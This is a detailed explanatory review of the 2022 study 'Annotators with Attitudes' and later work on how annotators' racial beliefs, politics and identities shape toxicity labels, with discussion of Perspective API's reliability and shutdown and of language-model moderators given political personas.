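# "Annotators with Attitudes": how annotators' beliefs and identities shape toxicity labels

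## What did the 2022 study ask, and how was it carried out?

Toxicity detection is the automatic flagging of text that people would find hateful, abusive or offensive. Online platforms use it to moderate comments, and AI developers use it to filter their chatbots' training data and output. The software that does the flagging, called a classifier, learns to reproduce the judgments of annotators, people whom researchers pay or ask to label thousands of posts.

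In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked how much toxicity ratings vary with annotators' identities and beliefs. The six researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, ran two online studies in which Americans of differing race and politics rated posts and then answered questions about themselves. They also ran a small test comparing these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector.

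### The usual way to make a toxicity dataset

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, give a well-documented example of the standard procedure. To find personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, they tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. At least ten crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) then judged each of 115,737 comments. The researchers removed workers who scored below 70% on test questions with preset answers. They counted a comment as an attack if most of its annotators called it one, and trained the classifier on that single label.

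Almost every step here removes disagreement from the data. The majority vote removes the most, because a comment that six out of ten annotators call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten do. This can discard a lot of information. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) collected five judgments on each of 80,000 tweets, after merging the categories that workers kept confusing. At least four of the five workers agreed on about 56% of the tweets. On the remaining 44%, two or more workers had not chosen the winning label.

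Treating those workers as mistaken makes sense for some questions, such as whether an image contains a bird. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) contrasts that question with whether a comment is toxic, where more than one answer can be reasonable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement. Annotators may hold different views of the correct label, or they may express their own view inconsistently, for instance because their attention slips. A majority vote discards both kinds of disagreement.

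Early on, Wulczyn and colleagues also trained classifiers on the share of annotators who saw an attack, so that seven votes out of ten became 0.7. Those classifiers were slightly better even at predicting the majority's verdict, but the single label remained the norm. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that most merged their ratings into one label, 48 of them by simple majority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) still describes the practice as routine. More than half of the surveyed datasets, 78, gave no information about the annotators' demographics, and only three gave their political leanings. With most of these datasets, nobody can check afterwards whether a different group of annotators would have produced different labels.

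### Earlier evidence that the annotator matters

Zeerak Waseem's earlier paper, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), compared crowdworkers' labels with those of feminist and anti-racist activists. The crowdworkers labeled more tweets as hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how toxicity labels vary with dialect. African American English (AAE) is a family of dialects of US English spoken mainly, but not only, by Black Americans. Using two popular Twitter datasets, one of them Founta's, they estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in AAE. Tweets that looked more like AAE were more often labeled "offensive" and "abusive". Classifiers trained on these datasets reproduced the pattern. One wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive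 AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

Such a pattern does not prove that annotators misjudged anything, since the AAE tweets in a dataset could be ruder than the rest. So the researchers added an experiment in which three separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those shown the dialect and 30.1% for those given the race prompt. The race prompt also lowered the share who found the tweet offensive themselves, from 26.9% to 18.0%, but the dialect information made no statistically significant difference to that question. Because the tweets were the same in every group, their wording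 cannot explain these differences. However, three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Who, why and what

The 2019 experiment varied what annotators knew, but it did not show which annotators rate AAE as offensive, or whether the same people also overlook racism against Black Americans. In 2022, Sap and colleagues asked who rates a post as toxic, why they do so, and what kind of post it is. For the first question, they recorded annotators' race, gender and political leaning. For the second, they measured seven attitudes, each with an attitude scale, a short set of survey questions whose answers are combined into one score.

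| Scale | Belief or tendency | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free offensive speech | Even hateful speech should go unrestricted | 5 | "People should be allowed to say things that others may consider offensive" |
| Harm of hate speech | Such speech hurts the people it targets | 3 | "Offensive language is harmful to minorities" |
| Racist beliefs | Denial of racial inequality, resentment of minorities | 5 | "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States" |
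| Traditionalism | Respect for elders, duty and established norms | 4 | How important "traditions and customs" are as a guiding principle |
| Language purism | English has a correct form | 4 | "There exists such a thing as good proper English" |
| Empathy | Seeing and feeling things from another's side | 4 | Imagining oneself in someone's place before criticising them |
| Altruism | Unselfish concern for others | 2 | How important "equality, equal opportunity for all" is as a guiding principle |

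The racist-beliefs items come from the Modern Racism Scale, which the psychologist John McConahay published in 1986. "Annotators with Attitudes" introduced the language purism scale and adapted the others from earlier work.

These scales overlap a good deal. Pearson's r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together), with 0 meaning no such relation. Among participants in the first study, racist-beliefs scores rose with conservatism (r = 0.70) and fell as belief in the harm of hate speech rose (r = −0.71). Altruism, whose two items concern social justice and equality, fell as conservatism rose (r = −0.52). When several of these scores correlate with a rating, it is hard to tell which of them matters. Some scales also measure nearly the same thing as the ratings they are meant to explain. For example, someone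 who agrees that offensive language harms minorities has nearly said how offensive they find an anti-Black post. The researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs, so "why" here means which beliefs accompany a rating. The paper also uses "bias" for any skew in ratings, whether or not it harms a group.

For "what", they chose three kinds of text:

- Anti-Black posts express racial prejudice, openly or by implication. One in the first study states a preference against Black doctors; another asks why there is no white history month.
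- AAE posts contain vocabulary and spellings typical of the dialect. Those in the first study are everyday remarks, about sneakers or a friend's good advice.
- Vulgar posts contain swearwords. The authors kept plain swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, apart from slurs and other vulgar words for groups of people, since a slur can be vulgar and racist at once.

The researchers based their predictions on work in social psychology. They expected conservatives, and people who scored high on racist beliefs or support for free offensive speech, to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic, and people who see hate speech as harmful to rate them as more toxic. For posts in African American English (AAE), they expected higher toxicity ratings from white annotators, conservatives, and people who scored high on racist beliefs, traditionalism or language purism. They also expected conservatives,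 traditionalists and language purists to find vulgar posts more offensive.

### Study 1: many people, 15 posts

The first study, which the paper calls "breadth-of-workers", had 641 people rate the same 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in AAE and five vulgar. The authors searched Founta and colleagues' tweets for AAE and vulgar posts, using an automatic dialect detector and a list of swearwords. They took anti-Black candidates from a collection by the sociologist Zuleyka Zevallos. Three trained student assistants checked every candidate for vulgarity and for offensiveness to minorities. The authors chose the final 15 from the posts on which all three agreed, so each is a clear example of only one kind.

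The researchers recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks whose workers are mostly white and lean liberal. To get a more varied group, they first ran a very short survey about race and politics, with a title that encouraged people of colour and conservatives to take part. The title stressed free speech in some rounds and hate speech in others, which may have drawn people with firm views on either. They stopped recruiting once they had at least 200 Black and 200 conservative workers, but evidently not all of them completed the main survey. Of the final 641 participants, 85% were white, 13% (about 83 people) were Black, 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative. All lived in the United States.

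The main survey ran from 10 March to 5 April 2021 and paid each participant $4.33. Participants rated all 15 posts, then answered every item on the seven scales, and gave their demographics last. Three attention checks tested whether they were reading. Putting the attitude questions after the posts kept questions about racism from influencing the ratings. The ratings could still have influenced the attitude answers, since someone who has just called five posts racist may want to sound consistent.

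Participants answered three questions about each post: how toxic, hateful, disrespectful or offensive it seemed "to you", how much it could seem so "to anyone", and how racist it was in their opinion. Answers ran from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Very much so"), according to *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which reuses the data. Sap and colleagues did not define toxicity. They wanted each annotator's own opinion, an approach that Röttger and colleagues call descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Founta's workers, by contrast, had to confirm that they had read a definition of every label.

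"Annotators with Attitudes" averages the "to you" and "to anyone" answers into one "offensiveness" score because the two were closely correlated. But this score mixes a person's own reaction with a guess about other people's, and the 2019 experiment had shown that annotators say "offensive to someone" far more readily than "offensive to me". The racism question is scored separately.

For each participant, the authors averaged the ratings of the five posts of each kind, then related that average to the participant's attitudes and identity. They report Pearson's r for the attitude scales and for politics. For gender and race they report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A d of 0.5 means the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart.

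With ten personal characteristics, three kinds of post and two scores, there are 60 associations to test, and chance alone would make a few look real. "Annotators with Attitudes" uses the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but in study 1 applies it only to associations the researchers had not predicted. It also reports associations with p-values up to 0.075, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if none really existed.) In a sample of 641, an uncorrected correlation (r) of about 0.08 passes the usual cut-off but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The size of r therefore matters more than statistical significance in study 1.

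### Study 2: many posts, six raters each

The second study, "breadth-of-posts", imitates an ordinary toxicity dataset, with 173 annotators, again from Mechanical Turk, labelling 571 posts. The AAE posts again came from Founta's tweets. The anti-Black posts came from the dataset in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). They differ from ordinary social media posts because trained annotators wrote or adapted them, many with the aim of fooling a hate speech classifier.

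The kinds of text could overlap in this sample, which had 270 AAE posts and 113 anti-Black posts. Posts of either kind could also be vulgar; 196 posts in the sample contained plain swearwords and 217 contained vulgar words for groups of people. The authors left out anti-Black posts that the detector classed as AAE, because a slur in such a post may be a joke among insiders, and the earlier label "racist" might reflect a misreading of the dialect.

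Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, giving 3,426 ratings. The authors discarded 255 because the annotator had failed an attention check, which left 3,171, or about 18 per annotator. Of the 173 annotators, 76% were white and 20% (about 35 people) were Black; 54% were liberal and 30% were conservative. To keep the task short, the authors asked only one question per attitude, using the item that had correlated most strongly with toxicity ratings in study 1. The short version is therefore tuned to predict ratings and may capture the broader belief less well.

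Because annotators rated different numbers of posts, simple averages would no longer do. The authors used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some annotators rating higher than others overall:

rating = baseline + β × attitude + annotator's own offset + error

The regression coefficient β is the predicted change in the rating when the attitude score goes up by one unit. The offset accounts for how harshly or leniently a person rates in general. Each model contains only one attitude or identity, so it cannot separate racist beliefs from conservatism, for example.

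In study 1, everyone rated the same posts and answered the full scales, so differences between annotators cannot come from having seen different posts, and even weak associations are detectable. However, fifteen hand-picked posts are weak evidence about anti-Black or AAE posts in general. Study 2 can show whether a pattern appears across hundreds of messier posts, rated under conditions like those that produce real training data, but it had far fewer annotators and measured their beliefs more crudely.

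Study 2's model also lacks an offset for each post, so it leaves in the error the differences between posts that nearly everyone finds worse and those they find milder. The balanced panel of six helps, because every post went to the same mix of white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators, but it does not balance attitudes within those groups. The model also assumes that an attitude matters equally for every post. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, had warned that researchers seldom account for how they sample the materials they show participants. An analysis that ignores this sampling can support conclusions about new people, but it gives only weak support for conclusions about new posts. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, did the reverse of Study 2, including a term for each text but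 none for each annotator. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, included both and found that most earlier analyses of annotation variation did not.

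## What did it find, and how well do the findings hold up?

In both 2022 studies, people who scored high on racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings than other people did. The evidence that they also rate posts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic is much weaker, and the details differ between the two studies.

The table gives the main associations as correlations (r) for study 1 and regression coefficients (β) for study 2, so their sizes can't be compared between studies. A dagger marks a near-significant result (p between 0.05 and 0.075), and "none" means no significant association.

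| Posts | Annotator trait | Study 1: offensive (r) | Study 1: racist (r) | Study 2: offensive (β) | Study 2: racist (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist beliefs | −0.513 | −0.574 | −0.131 | −0.185 |
| Anti-Black | Harm of hate speech | 0.451 | 0.528 | 0.117† | 0.154 |
| Anti-Black | Free offensive speech | −0.394 | −0.467 | none | −0.138† |
| Anti-Black | Conservatism | −0.374 | −0.441 | none | none |
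| AAE | Racist beliefs | none | 0.089 | 0.133† | none |
| AAE | Conservatism | none | 0.076† | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| AAE | Traditionalism | none | none | 0.137 | 0.110† |
| Vulgar | Traditionalism | 0.252 | none | none | none |
| Vulgar | Conservatism | 0.171 | none | 0.134† | 0.196 |

### Anti-Black posts

Squaring a correlation (r) gives the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line relation accounts for. A five-item scale of racist beliefs accounts for about 26% (0.513²) of the variation in participants' offensiveness ratings and 33% of the variation in their racism ratings. These are large shares for one short questionnaire.

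Identity accounts for much less of the variation in ratings than attitudes do. Women gave higher ratings than men (d = 0.321 for offensiveness and 0.341 for racism). Black participants found the posts more offensive than white participants did (d = 0.301), but the gap is only a quarter of a point on the five-point scale (3.85 versus 3.59). The two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly. When these differences are converted to the measure used for attitudes, race accounts for about 1% of the variation in offensiveness ratings in this mostly white sample and gender for 2 to 3%, compared with 14% for politics.

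In study 2, racist beliefs and views on the harm of hate speech are still associated with ratings, but politics, race and gender no longer are. If answers and ratings both stayed on their original five-point scales, someone who fully endorses the racist-beliefs item would rate an anti-Black post about half a point less offensive and about three quarters of a point less racist than someone who rejects it.

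The failure to find a race effect is only weak evidence against one, because a sample with some 35 Black annotators can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation, and the difference in study 1 was 0.3 standard deviations. The failure to find a politics effect is more surprising. The association in study 1 was strong enough that a sample of 173 people should usually be enough to detect it, although each person rated only about four anti-Black posts.

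### AAE and vulgar posts

In study 1, no attitude or identity was associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts. Racist beliefs and conservatism were associated with slightly higher racism ratings, but each accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Even the association with racist beliefs would not pass a correction for multiple tests. Sap and colleagues tested five predicted associations for AAE posts on two ratings each, and made no such correction. The association with racist beliefs (r = 0.089 among 641 people) has a p-value of about 0.02, but a Holm correction over the ten tests would have required 0.005.

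Study 2 gives firmer results for politics, with conservatives rating AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. For racist beliefs, it reverses the pattern from study 1, with a near-significant association with offensiveness ratings and none with racism ratings. The only AAE association found in both studies is between conservatism and racism ratings, and it was only near-significant in study 1.

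The studies' results may differ because they used different posts. Study 1's AAE posts contained no swearing, but study 2's could include swearwords and slurs. Conservatives gave higher racism ratings to AAE posts containing a reclaimed slur (one that members of the targeted group use among themselves). The difference was 0.465, more than twice the figure for AAE posts in general. Conservatives also gave higher racism ratings to posts with plain swearwords. Study 2 therefore cannot show that conservatives were reacting to the dialect itself.

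White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE posts in either study, which surprised the researchers, but this is only weak evidence that race makes no difference. In study 1, the gap in offensiveness ratings was d = 0.14, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.23 because there were only about 83 Black participants. The true gap could be zero, or it could be larger than the gap for anti-Black posts.

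White participants and liberals rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the vulgar ones (d of about 0.2) in an exploratory analysis, while Black participants and conservatives did not. This fits poorly with the idea that conservatives are the ones who see racism in AAE. White participants and liberals were the larger groups, though, so small differences were easier to detect among them.

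The paper's abstract reports two main findings: conservatives and people with high racist-beliefs scores judged anti-Black posts less harshly than others did, and AAE posts more harshly. It calls both "strong associations", but that description fits only the first. In study 1, racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts and no detectable share for AAE posts. For racism ratings, the figures are 33% and 0.8%.

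The results for vulgar posts lie in between. As predicted, traditionalists, conservatives and language purists found swearing more offensive. Traditionalism accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings, conservatism for 3% and purism for 1%. In study 2, traditionalism was no longer associated with ratings of posts containing plain swearwords. Sap and colleagues give the study 2 results for vulgar posts little weight because many of the posts were also anti-Black or in AAE.

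### Weaknesses in the 2022 evidence

Sap and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Other attitude scales might have given different results, and the software that picked out AAE posts may have skewed the selection. They studied racism but not, for example, sexism or homophobia, and all their participants lived in the United States.

The researchers are less cautious about cause and effect. They conclude that identities and beliefs affect how people perceive toxicity, but neither study changed anyone's beliefs. Upbringing, news habits or personal experience of racism could shape both a person's attitudes and their ratings.

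The racist-beliefs scale and the anti-Black posts also overlap in content, a second problem that the paper does not discuss. The scale includes the claims that discrimination is no longer a problem and that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Among the five anti-Black posts in study 1, one plays down anti-Black racism by comparing it with the past treatment of Italians, and in another the writer complains about getting no government benefits for being white. Someone who agrees with the scale items probably agrees with these posts too, and people seldom call their own opinions racist. To that extent, the correlation of −0.513 shows only that participants were consistent. The overlap cannot fully explain the association, because the association also appeared in study 2, whose 113 anti-Black posts came from a different source.

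The AAE result in study 1 also rests on just five harmless remarks, and five others might have given a different one.

Asking about attitudes after the ratings may also have distorted the results, but asking beforehand carries its own risk. In an experiment reported in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 annotators rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Those who first talked with a chatbot about their own experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 among those who went straight to the posts. The researchers accept that participants may have sensed what the study was looking for. Under either explanation, questions about the self can shift the ratings that follow, so asking them last was a reasonable choice.

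### Tests on larger datasets

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate online comments and then complete a questionnaire on moral values. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for world region. One of these values, "care" (a concern with protecting others from harm), helped explain the individual differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The effect is small, but the care questions are not about hate speech, so the finding is less open to the objection about overlapping content.

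Maurer and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2026. They reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, none from the 2022 studies, using regression models with terms for annotators and posts. The models also included up to 19 annotator characteristics, text features such as slur counts, and combinations of these.

One of the four datasets came from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, which had found that Black participants rated comments as more offensive than every other racial group did. When Maurer and colleagues repeated that analysis and added a term for each annotator, the estimate for Black annotators barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and the result was no longer significant. The standard error rose because only 262 people had supplied the roughly 13,000 ratings. Without an annotator term, the model counts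 some 50 ratings from one person as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. A sample of 262 people is too small to tell whether race matters, so the new result does not show that it is irrelevant. Study 2 of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) avoids this error because its model has a term for each annotator.

In two of the four datasets, the main analysis found no clear effect of any annotator characteristic by itself, though some had effects in combination. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In another, older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words. In a third, how much annotators valued care had an effect by itself. This agrees with the earlier finding by Davani and colleagues but does not independently confirm it, because both use the same pool of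 4,309 people.

In the fourth dataset, the characteristics with a consistent effect were whether the annotator thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Maurer and colleagues class these as attitudes, but they are nearly the same as judgments of toxicity, since someone who wants a comment taken down has usually already judged it toxic. Including these answers also makes broader attitudes look unimportant. If believing that online abuse is a serious problem leads people to want a comment removed, most of that belief's effect is counted as an effect of the removal answer.

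Because each model had hundreds of possible effects, Maurer and colleagues used a statistical technique that pushes small or uncertain estimates towards zero. They then counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 90% probability according to the model, excluded zero. They call this "quite a conservative approach", and a real but modest effect could easily fail the test.

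The reanalysis also does not directly test the 2022 findings. None of the four datasets includes a measure of annotators' racist beliefs, and the text features do not distinguish AAE or identify prejudice expressed without slurs. If a belief lowers ratings of anti-Black posts but not of others, averaging over all posts would hide most of its effect. The reanalysis does undermine any general claim that one demographic group rates posts as more toxic than another.

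### Does identity explain polarized ratings?

A group split evenly between 1s and 5s has the same average rating as one that agrees on 3. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore measured polarization, the extent to which a comment's ratings form two separate peaks. They move outward from the most common rating, find the largest rise in votes from one rating to the next, and divide it by the number of votes for the most common rating. If six annotators answer 1 and three answer 5, the polarization is 3/6, or 0.5. If all nine answer 1 or 2, it is 0.

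To see whether a group such as women accounts for the polarization, they compared its internal polarization with that of random groups of the same size:

group score = (group's polarization − random groups' polarization) / (1 − random groups' polarization)

They applied this to four datasets, including the ratings from study 2 of the 2022 paper. They concluded that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarization, but ethnicity was significant in only three of the datasets and gender in only two. The score for Black annotators was positive in two datasets and negative in a third.

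The meaning of the sign is unclear. By the formula, a negative score means that members of a group agree with one another more than random groups do, but in the paper's explanation, it means that the group is divided. In the 2022 data, women scored −0.244 and men 0.091, both significant. By the formula, women agreed with one another more than random groups did, and men slightly less. This is compatible with Sap and colleagues' finding no gender effect in study 2, because two groups can have similar averages and still differ in how much their members agree.

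The same data cannot support any conclusion about Black annotators, because the polarization measure needs at least three ratings from a group and study 2 had only two Black annotators per post. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos themselves estimate that reliable results may require up to 20 annotators per comment, while study 2 had six. They also draw new random groups for every comment, so a few unusual people who rated many comments can make their whole group look distinctive. Maurer and colleagues' annotator terms address this problem.

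### Beliefs compared with identities

The published correlations from study 1 allow a rough check that Sap and colleagues do not report. Racist beliefs and conservatism go together (r = 0.703), so either could be responsible for the other's association with ratings. A partial correlation estimates how two quantities relate among people who are alike on a third:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

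Here 1 is the racist-beliefs score, 2 the offensiveness rating of anti-Black posts and 3 conservatism. The result is about −0.38, so among people with the same politics, those with higher racist-beliefs scores still gave clearly lower ratings. Swapping beliefs and politics gives about −0.02, so conservatives and liberals with the same racist-beliefs score rated the posts almost identically. The small gap between Black and white participants also nearly disappears in the same calculation.

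This suggests that beliefs describe who rates anti-Black posts leniently better than identities do, although the overlap in content gives the racist-beliefs scale an advantage. Identity can still matter, because living as a Black American may shape what a person believes about racism, and those beliefs may shape the ratings. If so, holding beliefs constant would remove part of race's effect.

For some content, differences by identity are large. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of 23 Black raters, 70% judged the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 white raters. They chose this example as an illustration, but they also found strong combined effects of race and gender in their analysis of 1,340 conversations, particularly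 among South Asian and East Asian women. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared how separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither labeled the same comments. The pools differed significantly on content related to identity.

The direction of such differences varies, however. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group gave content about Black people higher toxicity ratings than Black raters did, the reverse of the small gap in study 1. Political differences can also reverse. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that conservatives tended to apply the hate speech label more often to posts about a US election. Munir and colleagues found no difference in harm ratings between annotators recruited for relevant personal experience, such as having migrated, and those without it.

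A person's race or politics doesn't predict well how harshly they will rate posts in general. Beliefs about racism and the harm of hate speech are better predictors of ratings for anti-Black posts. The 2022 result is solid evidence of that association, but not that the beliefs cause the ratings. Neither beliefs nor identities yet explain much of the variation in ratings of African American English (AAE).

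## What happens when such labels train moderation systems and chatbots?

A classifier trained on annotators' labels may also learn their leniency or harshness. Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this in Perspective API, which gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free service in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

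### The Perspective API test

The researchers collected Perspective's scores for the 571 posts from study 2. For each attitude scale, they split the annotators at the mean into high and low scorers, then calculated how closely Perspective's scores correlated with each group's ratings. They made the same comparison between identity groups, such as men and women.

On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (r = 0.17), though the difference was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English (AAE), the correlation with racism ratings was higher for women than for men by 0.22, for language purists than for non-purists by 0.14, and for traditionalists than for others by 0.10. The difference between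 white and Black annotators was only 0.08 (p = 0.07).

Sap and colleagues infer that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with high racist-beliefs scores do. A correlation can't show this, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of Perspective's scores or the annotators' ratings. If Jigsaw halved all of Perspective's scores, it would rate every post as less toxic, but the correlations would stay the same. The gap between the correlations could also arise because people who see strong racism in nearly every anti-Black post give ratings close to the maximum, which leaves little variation for Perspective's scores to correlate with.

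In study 2, neither gender nor language purism was significantly associated with how harshly annotators rated posts in African American English, but both made a difference to how well Perspective's scores matched those ratings. The match was poor throughout. Even the higher correlation for anti-Black posts, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ratings, perhaps partly because Perspective scores toxicity and the annotators were judging racism. The researchers call the analysis "merely a pilot study".

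The test also does not connect Perspective's behaviour to the people who labeled its training data, because Jigsaw never documented who they were. The team behind Perspective API knew that the labelers' identities could matter. Its research page lists Goyal and colleagues' study of separate rater pools, which also compared models trained on each pool's labels.

### The end of Perspective API

Anyone who wants to repeat the test has until 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen, and it will not help users move to another service.

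*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques.

Much of this work relied on scores staying consistent from year to year, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public record of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a popular set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Someone comparing old and new results could easily have mistaken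 an update to Perspective for an improvement in a chatbot.

Researchers also used the scores for purposes that Jigsaw had not validated. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score was 0.33 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are actually uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that get flagged. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues report in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than text in other languages, which made comparisons between countries risky too.

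Using Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the trained model creates another problem. If Perspective wrongly flags African American English (AAE), the filter removes harmless AAE text, and developers can't detect the loss from the model's toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues infer this problem from how developers used Perspective, but they did not measure how much it changed any model.

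After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to check old scores or rescore a benchmark. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare these scores with annotators' ratings of the same texts, but they can't use the archive to score new posts. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Jigsaw published more about its tool than most competitors did, so its faults are unusually easy to see.

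Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Jigsaw's Perspective API, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Newer tools such as Llama Guard are language models that read a definition of harmful content along with the text they classify, so whoever writes that definition now makes some of the choices that annotators used to make.

### Language models as moderators

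Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, tested whether political differences between annotators carry over into models trained on their labels. For each of 3,750 YouTube comments on news about LGBTQ+ topics, they collected labels from one Republican, one Democrat and one independent. The annotators marked each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant, rather than judging its toxicity.

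The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) three copies of Llama 3, an open language model, each on one political group's labels. They ran all three on 50,000 new comments from each of three news channels. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

| Pair | Human annotators | Models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
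| Democrat and independent | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republican and independent | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The Republicans differed most from the other two groups, and so did the model trained on their labels. For example, that model gave a positive label to a comment saying there is nothing shameful about transphobia, and the other two gave it a negative one. The models' higher agreement figures do not show that training reduced the political gap, because the models labeled different comments, most of them probably irrelevant. Two models trained on different annotators from the same party would also disagree to some extent, but Pofcher and colleagues do not report how much, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement among the three models is political.

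Models with no fine-tuning also matched Republicans' labels least. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched Democrats' labels 59.6% of the time, independents' 58.6% and Republicans' 55.2%. Llama 3 and Mistral showed similar gaps of three to four points between the parties.

An operator can also change a language model's judgments without new labels, by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models fill in a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented characters, or personas. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme positions, then asked the model to play each one while identifying hateful content.

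Giving models a persona barely changed their accuracy on text. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 80.8% without a persona and averaged 81.3% with one, although one small model became less accurate at judging memes. Personas did change how often models flagged posts. Llama-3.1-70B labeled 31.5% of 10,000 posts hateful when it answered as characters from the authoritarian right, and 36.7% when it answered as characters from the libertarian left. Its accuracy was 78.9% and 77.9%, respectively.

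By a rough calculation from the published error rates, the left-libertarian personas caught about 210 more hateful posts than the right-authoritarian ones, but also wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. These differences nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure, even though the first affects people targeted by hateful posts and the second affects people who write harmless ones.

On 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, the two larger text models were more likely to flag attacks on their persona's own side. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 68.0% of attacks on Republicans with right-wing personas and 55.5% with left-wing ones. For attacks on liberals, it flagged 51.0% with right-wing personas and 69.6% with left-wing ones. The smallest text model instead flagged more posts when given left-wing personas, whichever group the posts attacked.

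Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, so their experiment shows how prompts can affect a model but doesn't measure how much real annotators' politics would. Both studies also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may behave differently.

### Human feedback

To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers ask people to rate its replies or choose between them. They then train a reward model to predict those judgments and adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from it, or they adjust the chatbot directly to make the preferred replies more likely.

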